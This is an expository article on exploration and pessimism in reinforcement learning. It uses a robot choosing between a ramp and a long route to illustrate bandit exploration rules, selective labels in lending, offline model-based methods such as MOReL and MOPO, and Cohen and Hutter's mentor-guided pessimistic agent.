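Short bursts of exploration don't remove the risk of abandoning a good action either. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, modelled a series of newcomers who see all earlier results and then make a fixed number of choices each. On each turn, a newcomer can choose one of two uncertain options or skip. It plans perfectly for its own benefit, so it may try an option early to use what it learns a few turns later. Even so, the newcomers have a positive probability of abandoning the better option after a few tries, whether they care about their total, best or worst result. This is because each newcomer explores only as much as helps it within its own few choices. A robot is in a similar position if it plans one working day at a time and gives no weight to what it could learn today for use next month.

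### When greedy learning succeeds

Greedy learning can work if experience with one option reveals enough about the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes exactly when it works for problems with a finite set of possible reward functions. Failure depends on what the paper calls a decoy, a false reward function that makes an inferior option look best but is correct about that option's own reward.

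The belief that robots fall on 20% of ramp runs is a decoy because it makes the long route look best and gives that route its true value of 4. Every trip along the long route fits this false belief as well as the true one, so the robot never finds evidence against it. If the robot knew that the values of the two routes add up to 11.5, it could learn that the long route is worth 4 and infer that the ramp is worth 7.5, so no decoy would exist.

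If a problem has no decoy, the greedy agent's total loss grows only logarithmically with time. If it has one, then for some starting data the agent has a positive probability of staying with the inferior option forever. Slivkins and his co-authors extend the result to agents that pick the model of the environment that best fits their history and follow the best policy under it. For these agents, a decoy is an entire false world model. It correctly predicts everything the agent sees while following the best policy under that model, but it can still be wrong about the ramp.

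They found decoys for almost all instances of several standard bandit problems. When circumstances change from round to round, greedy learning succeeds if rewards follow a single linear rule and the circumstances vary enough. At the fork, one linear formula in slope, wetness and load would give the value of every route, so varied trips elsewhere would reveal the ramp's value too. If nearby cases have similar rewards but there is no such formula, greedy learning again fails for almost all instances. However, the theorems show only that the probability of lock-in is above zero, and Slivkins and colleagues note that it may be very small. The theorems also assume that the true model is among the candidates.

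### Four rules for exploring

Exploration means taking an action partly for the information it gives. Theorists judge an exploration rule by its regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with always taking the best option. A robot stuck on the long route loses 3.5 points a trip, so its regret grows linearly with the number of trips. Banihashem and colleagues (2026) recount that the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$ divided by the gap in average reward between the two options. If the gap may be arbitrarily small, the best achievable regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

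The simplest rule is to start with optimistic values. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or receive a reward of −1 for moving to a state that yields 2 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 1 and staying is worth 0. An agent whose starting value for moving is slightly below 0 never moves, while one whose starting value is slightly above 0 moves and finds the better state.

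At the ramp, a Beta(1, 99) prior acts like a record of 100 runs with one fall. A fall on the first real run raises the expected rate only to 2%, so the robot keeps using the ramp. But the prior's optimism is limited, and a long enough streak of unlucky falls can outweigh it, so this rule makes lock-in very unlikely but not impossible.

An upper confidence bound is a bonus that never runs out. The agent picks the option with the highest score

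$$\hat\mu_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $t$ is the number of rounds and $c$ is a constant that reflects the range of rewards. Trying an option shrinks its bonus, while leaving it alone lets the bonus grow slowly. A tighter version, KL-UCB, works with the fall rate directly. When the observed rate $\hat p$ is above 12%, the robot still takes the ramp if

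$$n\left[\hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{0.12} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{0.88}\right] \le \ln t$$

The bracket measures how badly a true rate of 12% would fit the observed rate. A robot that falls on its first run tries the ramp again on the ninth trip. If it falls again, it waits until the 70th.

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, uses chance instead of a bonus. On each trip, the robot draws one fall rate at random from its current belief and acts as if that rate were true. If a robot with the Beta(1, 9) prior falls on its sixth run, the greedy version gives up, but the sampling version has a 55% chance of drawing a rate below 12% on the next trip. After a fall on the first run, the chance is still 34%, so the sampling robot soon goes back.

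KL-UCB and posterior sampling both keep regret logarithmic in problems like this one, provided that the fall rate doesn't change and the robot sees the result of every run. Posterior sampling also needs a prior that doesn't exclude the truth. If the ramp really is bad, exploring it causes extra falls. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule with good results on every such problem must keep trying the worse option at a certain minimum rate. If 20% of runs end in a fall, the number of tries over $T$ trips is about $38.6 \ln T$ in the long run, which is roughly 355 runs and 71 falls over 10,000 trips.

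R-max builds optimism into the world model. Until the agent has tried an action $m$ times in a given state, the model predicts that taking it there leads to the highest possible reward. After $m$ tries, the model uses the observed frequencies instead. The agent plans as if the model were true, so each plan leads either to real reward or to a state and action it hasn't yet learned about, even if that is many steps away.

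With high probability, an R-max agent acts close to optimally on all but a limited number of steps, a number that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. The proof assumes that the agent can count the states and that the dynamics stay fixed. By Hoeffding's inequality, $m = 306$ tries are enough to be 95% sure that a ramp with a 5% fall rate won't appear to have a rate above 12%. Neural world models have too many states to count, so designers often measure novelty by the disagreement among several models, and the guarantee no longer applies.

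The table compares the rules on a good ramp and a bad one. The figures for KL-UCB and posterior sampling are long-run approximations.

| Rule | Chance of abandoning a ramp with 5% falls for good | Expected falls on a ramp with 20% falls |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Beta(1, 9) prior | About 34% | Fewer than 2 before it stops |
| Optimistic start, Beta(1, 99) prior | Below 1 in 100 million | About 29 before it stops |
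| KL-UCB or posterior sampling | None | About 71 in 10,000 trips, and slowly rising |
| R-max, $m = 306$ | Below 5% | About 61 before it stops |

Each run on the bad ramp scores an average of 4 points less than the long route. KL-UCB therefore loses about 1,400 points there over 10,000 trips, while a greedy robot that wrongly gives up on the good ramp loses nearly 35,000. Exploration is the better choice here as long as the reward function accounts for all the damage a fall causes.

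Too much optimism can hurt performance. In a gridworld experiment in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), averaged over about 100 runs, agents that more strongly preferred uncertain options had higher regret because they explored too much. Risk-neutral and risk-averse agents performed almost identically, differing only slightly in their number of falls.

Another common choice is to explore at random. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it believes best, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. This prevents permanent lock-in if the random tries never stop, but a milder form of the hot stove effect can remain. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves that when one action gives a fixed reward at least as high as the average reward of each variable option, an ε-greedy agent with a slowly shrinking ε eventually chooses the fixed reward almost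 always, even over a variable option with the same average. The proof requires symmetric, continuous rewards. In simulations without that symmetry, the preference for certainty was weaker but still present.

### Exploration after a misleading log

These guarantees assume that all the agent's data come from the problem it now faces, and a skewed log breaks that assumption. The owners' thinned-out log, for example, records 50 falls in 240 ramp runs. If a robot using KL-UCB counts these runs as its own experience, it treats them as strong evidence and first tries the ramp only after about 1,800 trips. With the same log, posterior sampling would almost never draw a fall rate below 12%.

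Even when the robot does take the ramp, the old records keep its estimated fall rate high. If it falls on 5% of its own runs, it needs about 300 of them before the combined rate drops below 12%. If the designers doubt the log, they can count it as ten runs instead of 240. The robot then starts with a high estimated fall rate but also high uncertainty, so exploration can correct the estimate much sooner. The designers have to judge the log's reliability themselves because the exploration bonus depends on how much data the agent has.

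### The bank-loan problem

Lending has the same structure as the fork. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its model's training data never include evidence that a rejection was wrong. Researchers call such data selective labels.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies lenders whose published rule also influences who applies. In the worst case, a single round of retraining on accepted applicants alone can produce a model as far from the one complete data would have produced as the range of permitted models allows. A wrong rejection can also deny the applicant the chance to build a better record. In a lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), an approved applicant's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after a default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same.

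*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced PLOT, an early remedy for neural networks. In the paper's version of the problem, the lender gains 1 if an accepted applicant repays, loses 1 if the applicant defaults, and gets 0 for a rejection. When the model would reject an applicant, PLOT adds that applicant to the training data with the invented label "repaid" and retrains the model. If the retrained model predicts repayment, the lender accepts. One invented success can change the prediction when the log contains few similar cases, but not when it contains many similar defaults, so PLOT becomes less optimistic as real outcomes accumulate.

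The researchers tested PLOT on three public datasets, treating the target class in each as the people who repay. The tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a marketing call succeeded, and whether a handwritten digit was a 5. They averaged results over five runs, each with 2,000 steps of 32 cases. They compared PLOT with a greedy learner, an ε-greedy learner and NeuralUCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to a network's predictions. PLOT was competitive on all three datasets and had the lowest regret on the digits. Its results also varied much less between runs than those of the greedy learner and NeuralUCB. Among cases that the base model rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one.

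The experiments used only five runs, and none of the three datasets contained loans. Pacchiano and colleagues also proved that PLOT's regret grows only logarithmically, but the theorem assumes that good and bad applicants are clearly separable and that they arrive independently from a fixed population. It also requires settings tailored to the problem, whereas the experiments used simpler ones.

A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (Gal, Singh and colleagues, 2023), tested PLOT under harder conditions. It ran each method 25 times for 2,500 steps, used five ways of sampling the cases, and included two real credit datasets. On average, PLOT only tied with NeuralUCB on the digits and one of the credit datasets. The paper's own method, AdOpt, had lower regret than PLOT on all four datasets compared, with paired t-values between 4.1 and 6.9 (above 2 is conventionally significant).

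AdOpt uses a second classifier, trained on a representation that makes accepted applicants hard to distinguish from new ones. On the income data, this classifier identified 83% of the good cases, while the ordinary greedy classifier identified 59%. But only 31% of the cases it would accept were good, compared with 78% for the greedy classifier. Per 100 applicants, 24 of them good, the greedy classifier would accept about 14 good and 4 bad ones, while the second would accept about 20 good and 46 bad. If each good acceptance gains 1 and each bad one loses 1, the greedy classifier would gain 10, while the second, used alone, would lose 26. AdOpt therefore uses the second classifier only to select which rejected applicants PLOT should reconsider.

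The experiments used small networks and are now several years old, but they are still useful for showing that a lender who explores makes a number of bad loans for each extra good applicant it finds. An exploration method is useful if it keeps that number low.

### Irreversible failures

A bank can absorb some bad loans, but a hospital can't give patients a treatment just to find out whether it kills them. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, while its benefits go mainly to later users. The standard guarantees offer little protection against these risks. R-max's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so a robot that is broken at the foot of the ramp counts as near-optimal if it does about as well as a broken robot can.

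Whether exploring helps depends partly on the reward function. If the penalty for a fall is more than 110 points, the long route is better anyway, and the robot has nothing to gain from exploring.

If the ramp might still be the better route after counting the full harm of a fall, the designers can limit the trial. Suppose they allow up to 26 ramp runs and stop at the fourth fall. A ramp that causes a fall on 5% of runs has a 3.9% chance of failing this test, compared with a 34% chance that the greedy robot gives up on it. A ramp that causes a fall on 20% of runs fails the test 79% of the time. If it passes, the robot keeps using it, and further falls correct the estimate. The trial causes at most four falls, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to eventually find the better route, because a good ramp that fails the trial isn't tried again.

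Limits work badly when even one failure is too many. To show with 95% confidence that the fall rate is below 12%, the robot needs 24 runs without a fall. If the true rate is 5%, it has only a 29% chance of completing them. More evidence is needed when a fall does more damage. If the robot loses 1,000 points for a fall, the ramp is worth taking only when the fall rate is below 0.6%, which takes about 500 runs without a fall to show. So the objection holds for direct trials in the most dangerous cases.

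A simulator can supply thousands of runs without damage, but its predictions may also be wrong. If engineers train it on the old log, it will repeat the inflated fall rate however many runs they simulate. Building it from measurements of the ramp and the robot's wheels at least makes its errors independent of that log. Even a few real runs in the safest conditions provide a check that the simulator can't.

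Supervision can make real failures less harmful. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, explains that social life counteracts the bias because friends and bosses expose people to activities they would otherwise avoid. An operator can do the same for a robot by sending it down the ramp on a tether that catches it when it slips. The robot might then lose 1 point for a slip instead of 40, and it still learns how often it slips.

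However, the operator's caution can distort the data. Suppose the operator stops 15% of runs, but the robot would have fallen on only 5%. If the log counts every stopped run as a fall, the ramp's estimated value drops to 2.5 and the robot avoids it again. The log needs to record an intervention as a separate outcome, and the operator has to let some doubtful runs continue on the tether to find out how many would have ended in a fall.

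## Pessimism built in on purpose when the data are fixed

An agent that can gather data should lean towards optimism, because trying an overrated action exposes the mistake. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset is fixed, so an overrated action can stay in the plan until the agent is deployed, perhaps with patients or on a public road.

Planning makes this worse because it picks the highest predictions, and an unusually high prediction is often an error. Suppose the robot's map shows 20 shortcuts that no driver ever took, all with a true value of 0. The model's predictions for them are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 20 predictions will average 9.3, and about three times in four it will exceed the ramp's correct 7.5, so the robot will take a worthless shortcut instead of the ramp.

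Researchers call this model exploitation, and the usual defence is deliberate pessimism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, describes the aim as keeping the model from falsely predicting profitable transitions in regions its training data don't cover.

### Two ways to build in caution

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, put the caution into the model's transitions. They train four neural networks on the same log, each from a different random start. For each state and action, they measure the largest disagreement between any two networks' predictions of the next state:

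$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert$$

Networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the method marks the action as unknown in that state.

The next step is to edit the model so that every unknown action leads with certainty to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it loses $\kappa$ points on every step. Known actions keep their predicted results and normal rewards. An ordinary planner then looks for the best policy in the edited model.

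If the networks disagree about the ramp, the edited model sends the robot to HALT, whatever they predict on average. Kidambi and colleagues note that the method can mark an action as unknown even when the model predicts it correctly, because it tests whether the data can guarantee accuracy.

Some later methods end the episode with a reward of 0 instead of a large loss, as in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is cautious only if the agent could earn more than 0 by continuing. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, the agent would have a reason to end the episode early.

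Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, change the rewards instead. Their agent plans with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the model's uncertainty about the action and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this rule the agent may take a few uncertain steps if the reward beyond them is large enough, whereas MOReL's model ends the journey at the first one. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the same penalty to train policies for real robots.

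The penalty comes from an exact formula for the model's error. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return in the real world and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the learned model. If both use the same rewards, then

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[G(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the expectation follows the policy through the learned model. $G(s,a)$ is the average true value of the next states the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next states that really follow. Nobody can compute $G$ without knowing the true values, but a bound on the model's error also bounds $G$. So if $u$ is never smaller than the model's error and $\lambda$ is large enough for the scale of the rewards, subtracting $\lambda u$ at every step gives a return no higher than the real one.

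No practical measure of uncertainty is guaranteed to meet that condition. Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict a range of outcomes. They set $u$ to the widest spread any of the networks predicts, and they tune $\lambda$.

This choice of $u$ penalizes real randomness as well as uncertainty from limited data. The ramp's payoff has a standard deviation of 10.9 points even when the model's 5% fall rate is exactly right. If $u$ were that standard deviation, any $\lambda$ above 0.32 would keep the robot off the ramp permanently, because more data would not shrink the penalty. Disagreement among networks, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives as the typical measure in methods like MOPO, avoids most of this problem because it falls as data accumulate.

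### What the guarantee requires

Both methods come with a lower-bound guarantee, meaning that a policy's return in the pessimistic model can't exceed its real return by more than a limited amount. For MOReL, if rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and the model knows how episodes start, then for every policy

$$J_{\text{pess}}(\pi) \le J(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's largest error, over all known actions, in the probability of any set of next states. If $\alpha$ is small, a policy with a high return in the pessimistic model therefore also does well in the world.

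$\alpha$ has to be very small for the guarantee to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, returns run from −100 to 100, and an $\alpha$ of 0.01 makes the error term 198, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Reducing the error term to 10 requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0005. The theorem shows why the design makes sense, but it isn't enough to certify a particular robot. In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, the return in the pessimistic model stayed close to the real return and never rose far above it.

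A second result limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. Part of the loss shrinks with more data and better planning. The remaining part is at most

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

where $T$ is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With the same numbers, the limit is 200 points if that happens immediately, 73 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 500. A gap in the data at the start of the best route can therefore cost far more than one near its end. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better, because a log may contain no information about the action that matters.

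For MOPO, the corresponding result is

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \left[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets along its path in the model. The learned policy nearly matches any good policy that stays where the model is reliable, including the behaviour policy that produced the log.

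These results lead to a weaker demand on the data than full coverage. The log doesn't have to show every action, only the ones the best policy would take. Theorists write this condition, called single-policy coverage, as

$$\sup_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} < \infty$$

where $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often the best policy $\pi^*$ visits a state and takes an action there, and $\mu(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. At the fork, the best policy always takes the ramp. If 1% of the logged choices were ramp runs, the ratio is 100, so the condition holds but the learner needs a lot of data. If no driver took the ramp, the ratio is infinite and the condition fails.

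The coverage condition concerns how much of the ramp appears in the log, and the theory assumes that the recorded results follow the real transition probabilities. If the log's owners deleted most of the successful runs, the log can still satisfy the condition, yet an agent trained on it can give the ramp a low value.

### The penalty at the fork

The simplest penalty depends only on the number of trials. For example, the robot could subtract $10/\sqrt{n}$ from the ramp's estimated value, where $n$ is the number of logged ramp runs. The long route has so many records that its penalty is negligible, and its score stays at 4. The ramp's estimated value, before the penalty, is the correct 7.5 throughout the table.

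| Logged ramp runs | Penalty | Ramp's score | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Long route |
| 8 | 3.5 | 4.0 (3.96) | Long route |
| 9 | 3.3 | 4.2 | Ramp |
| 25 | 2.0 | 5.5 | Ramp |

In a log of 1,000 trips, the robot avoids the ramp if eight trips used it and takes it if nine did. Its choice depends only on how many of the logged trips used the ramp, even though every estimate is correct.

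In general, for a penalty of $c/\sqrt{n}$ and a true advantage of $\Delta$ points, the agent needs more than $(c/\Delta)^2$ trials to establish the advantage, so smaller advantages take more trials. If the long route were worth 6, the ramp would be better by only 1.5 points, and the robot would need 45 runs.

The constant 10 is low. A single run's reward can be anywhere from −40 to 10, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the penalty would have to be about $61/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the ramp's score below its true value with 95% confidence. The robot would then need 306 runs, as many as R-max needed to settle the same question by exploring.

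In a real log, luck also moves the estimate. Suppose the log has 25 runs and the robot goes the long way in a tie. Without the penalty, it would reject the good ramp if three or more runs ended in falls, which happens 13% of the time. With the penalty, two falls are enough, and the chance rises to 36%. In return, the penalty protects against bad ramps. If a ramp's fall rate is 20%, the robot would wrongly accept it 10% of the time without the penalty, but only 3% of the time with it.

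Here, wrongly rejecting a ramp loses 3.5 points a trip, and wrongly accepting one loses 4. For this one choice, the penalty is worthwhile only if bad ramps are nearly three times as common as good ones. It helps much more with the 20 shortcuts, where the planner has many chances to pick one whose value is overestimated.

### Gains and losses on benchmarks

Most of the experimental evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets recorded from simulated robots. Its locomotion tasks use a "halfcheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Random" datasets come from an untrained policy and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" datasets, which Yu and colleagues call "mixed", contain everything a policy did while learning. "Medium-expert" datasets usually combine partly trained and expert behaviour.

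Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the method it builds on, which uses a learned model without the penalty. MOPO scored higher on 11 of 12 datasets, though results varied widely between runs on several of them. On the halfcheetah medium-expert data, MOPO averaged 63.3 and MBPO averaged 9.7. Kidambi and colleagues tested an agent that planned in a learned model without built-in pessimism. It did well at first, but on three of their four robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, as it learned to exploit the model's errors.

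The exception in Yu and colleagues' results was the hopper's medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for a policy that copied the log. The agent failed to use the good behaviour in its data. A later comparison lists MOPO at 81.6 on this task, so MOPO's settings or the dataset version probably explain much of the shortfall.

Pessimistic methods also perform worse when poor trajectories dominate the data. Kidambi and colleagues ran MOReL on pairs of equal-sized datasets, one from an untrained policy and one from a partly trained one. The figures are average returns over five runs.

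| Simulated robot | Log from untrained policy | Log from partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| Halfcheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

The partly trained policy earned only about 1,000 on three of the robots and 4,000 on the halfcheetah, so MOReL did much better than the policy that collected its data. The untrained policy produced less useful data. If a robot falls over at once, its log contains no running, so the pessimistic model treats running as unknown. Changing the source policy changes both the number of failures and the range of situations in the log, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

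Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) argued in *Don't Be Pessimistic Too Early* that MOReL applies its penalty too soon. Their model checks which states the agent could reach a few steps after an unknown action. If every state the agent could reach after $k$ steps is well understood, the model moves it to the worst of them and assigns the lowest possible reward to each step in between. If some reachable states are unknown at every depth it checks, the model sends the agent to a bad absorbing state, as MOReL does.

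A ramp might lead to either of two familiar streets, worth 6 and 9, and the model can't tell which. MOReL rejects the ramp, but a robot that looks one step ahead takes it because the ramp is worth at least 6. The robot would still avoid the ramp with the 5% fall rate if a fall were among the reachable states, because the worst of them would then be worth −40. In practice, the lookahead method considers only the single outcome that each network predicts, so it might miss a rare fall.

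Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a 10 × 10 grid with a treasure worth 50 points in one corner. MOReL's agent settled in an area with slightly higher rewards than usual and never found a way to the treasure, which was mostly surrounded by squares the agent had marked as unknown. The lookahead agent learned a policy similar to an expert's that reached the treasure.

One step of lookahead raised the total score over 12 D4RL datasets to 805.2, from 721.1 for a version of MOReL that used the same training algorithm. The largest gain was on the walker's medium-replay data, from 46.5 to 82.7, but on the walker's medium data the score fell from 76.8 to 64.5. The original MOReL totalled 773.0, but the lead over it is less certain because Wang and colleagues report their best scores during training, averaged over three runs, while the original figures average the last 100 rounds.

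### Planning without a penalty

A more radical alternative is to respond to uncertainty by gathering information. A fully pessimistic planner chooses the policy with the best worst case over all models $m$ that fit the data, $\max_\pi \min_m J(\pi, m)$. A Bayesian planner weights those models by their probability and maximises the average, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m[J(\pi,m)]$. Its policy can depend on everything it has observed since deployment, so it can try an action, see the result and change course.

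*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) first compares a penalized agent with a Bayesian one in a game with two slot machines. The first machine pays out half the time, and the log contains only plays on it. The networks disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first, so a large enough penalty for disagreement kept the agent on the first machine, however good the second one was. The Bayesian agent tried the second machine during the test and kept whichever was better.

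Trying the second machine is worthwhile over 100 rounds. If it pays out 90% of the time, an agent that switches to it earns 90 on average instead of 50. If it pays out only 10% of the time, an agent that gives up after ten tries earns about 4 less than it would have by staying with the first machine.

Longer tasks are harder because removing the penalty brings back overestimation. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, controls it with very long simulations. An agent usually estimates an action's value from the predicted rewards over $H$ simulated steps plus a guess for everything after them, which is weighted by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that guess has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. Longer simulations therefore rely less on the guess, where most of the overestimation arises, and more on predicted rewards. NEUBAY trains 100 networks and stops a simulation when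 their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log, but it doesn't lower any reward for uncertainty.

In tests on 33 datasets, NEUBAY had the best average score on seven, with a statistically significant lead on three. It was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets and five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Conservative methods still had the highest averages on all four groups of tasks. On D4RL locomotion, the best of them, VIPO, averaged 83.6 and NEUBAY 80.1. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, the best conservative model-based method averaged 64.9 and NEUBAY 28.8.

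Those methods differ in many ways besides pessimism, so a cleaner test is to add a penalty to NEUBAY and change nothing else. The table shows average scores, leaving out tasks where NEUBAY scored zero.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | Adroit, object handling (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
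| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered every average, and in AntMaze even a weak penalty severely hurt performance, so NEUBAY's poor result there doesn't come from a lack of caution. Ni and colleagues attribute it to narrow data, movements that are hard to model, and rewards too rare to guide exploration.

The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. On the hopper's medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and on its random data from 24.5 to 48.2, but each task needed a different penalty strength. Heavy penalties significantly lowered the scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, while most medium-expert results barely changed. This fits the slot-machine example, because an agent loses little by staying close to the logged behaviour when that behaviour is already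 good.

Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice for such benchmarks. A hospital with only its old records couldn't do that. The Bayesian agent must also be allowed to experiment after deployment. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety comes first.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also remove the uncertainty penalty, and they call their method, PSPO, free of pessimism. PSPO generates experience by drawing at random from a set of learned models, giving more weight to those that agree better with the agent's current value estimates. Lin and colleagues report better results than leading methods on both deterministic and random tasks.

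That description fits only the treatment of uncertainty, because PSPO still holds the policy close to a reference policy $\mu$. For fixed models, the best policy under its rule is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the pull towards $\mu$. If the reference policy takes the ramp 1% of the time and $\alpha$ is 1, the robot takes it on only 25% of trips, despite valuing both routes correctly. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the figure is 92%. If the reference policy never takes the ramp, neither does the robot.

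Weighting the models could also preserve a mistake. If the agent already values the ramp at 0, a model that predicts 20% falls matches that value exactly, while one that predicts the true 5% differs from it by 7.5 points and loses weight. Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the models' weights, the values and the policy become consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong about the ramp.

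### When staying close to the data is safer

The strongest evidence for caution comes from an experiment that trained agents on the wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number, or its negative. They trained several offline methods on dozens of these altered datasets from D4RL and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

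Many of the agents still behaved well. On the hopper task, agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also kept the hopper upright for longer, although the altered rewards did not encourage this.

Li and colleagues explain this by the effect of pessimism over a whole episode. An agent that predicts the worst outcomes outside its data chooses a course of action that keeps it within the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it is given while staying among the states and actions in the log. If all the logged behaviour is reasonably good, the agent can do well just by staying within it.

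A small grid world with a key and a pool of lava shows the mechanism. Recording stopped when a run touched the lava but continued to the end when a run reached the key, so the longest recordings were the successful ones. Li and colleagues trained an agent with a method that subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the robot does at the fork, and gives the lowest value to whatever would follow the end of a short recording. The trained agent went to the key under all three kinds of wrong reward, while a policy that copied the data failed. Copying isn't enough because an action that is common in the log can still lead towards the lava.

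The same mechanism can make an agent avoid a good action. If the robot's recorder loses its signal at the top of the ramp, every recorded ramp run ends there, while recorded trips on the long route continue to the goal. The rewards are correct and no recorded run shows a fall. But the pessimistic robot has no data on what follows the ramp, so it assumes the worst and avoids the ramp. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, a pessimistic agent can behave wrongly even with the right reward.

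Li and colleagues' result also complicates the case for broader data. Wider coverage improves the best policy an agent can learn from a correct reward, but it also means a wrong reward can do more harm. The result also implies that a high benchmark score may come partly from how the data were recorded, so they recommend training each method on wrong rewards as well, to measure how much the data contribute.

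### A cautious agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that gets the data it would otherwise miss from a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps learning while it acts, so it isn't strictly an offline learner.

The agent gives each possible world model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. It then selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. Suppose the robot gives 70% probability to a model in which 5% of ramp runs end in a fall and 30% to one in which 20% do. With $\beta = 0.6$, it considers only the first model and takes the ramp. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both models. The ramp's worst-case value is then 0, so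 the robot takes the long route.

The agent decides at random when to ask the mentor for help. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs, then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action, so the agent asks more often when it has more to gain.

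Suppose the robot at the fork is sure that the mentor would take the ramp. On a scale from 0 for a fall to 1 for a safe arrival, the ramp is worth 0.95 under the favourable model and the long route 0.88. If the margin is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, one of the examples Cohen and Hutter give, the robot asks the mentor on about one trip in 40. Each safe run under the mentor makes the unfavourable model less likely. After 13 safe runs in a row, that model's probability drops below 5%, and the robot starts to take the ramp on its own. Each fall adds about eight to the number of safe runs it needs.

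Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result for a broad class of events that have never happened before. For any event in this class, even one the designers never name, a high enough $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent will not cause the event unless the mentor has already done so.

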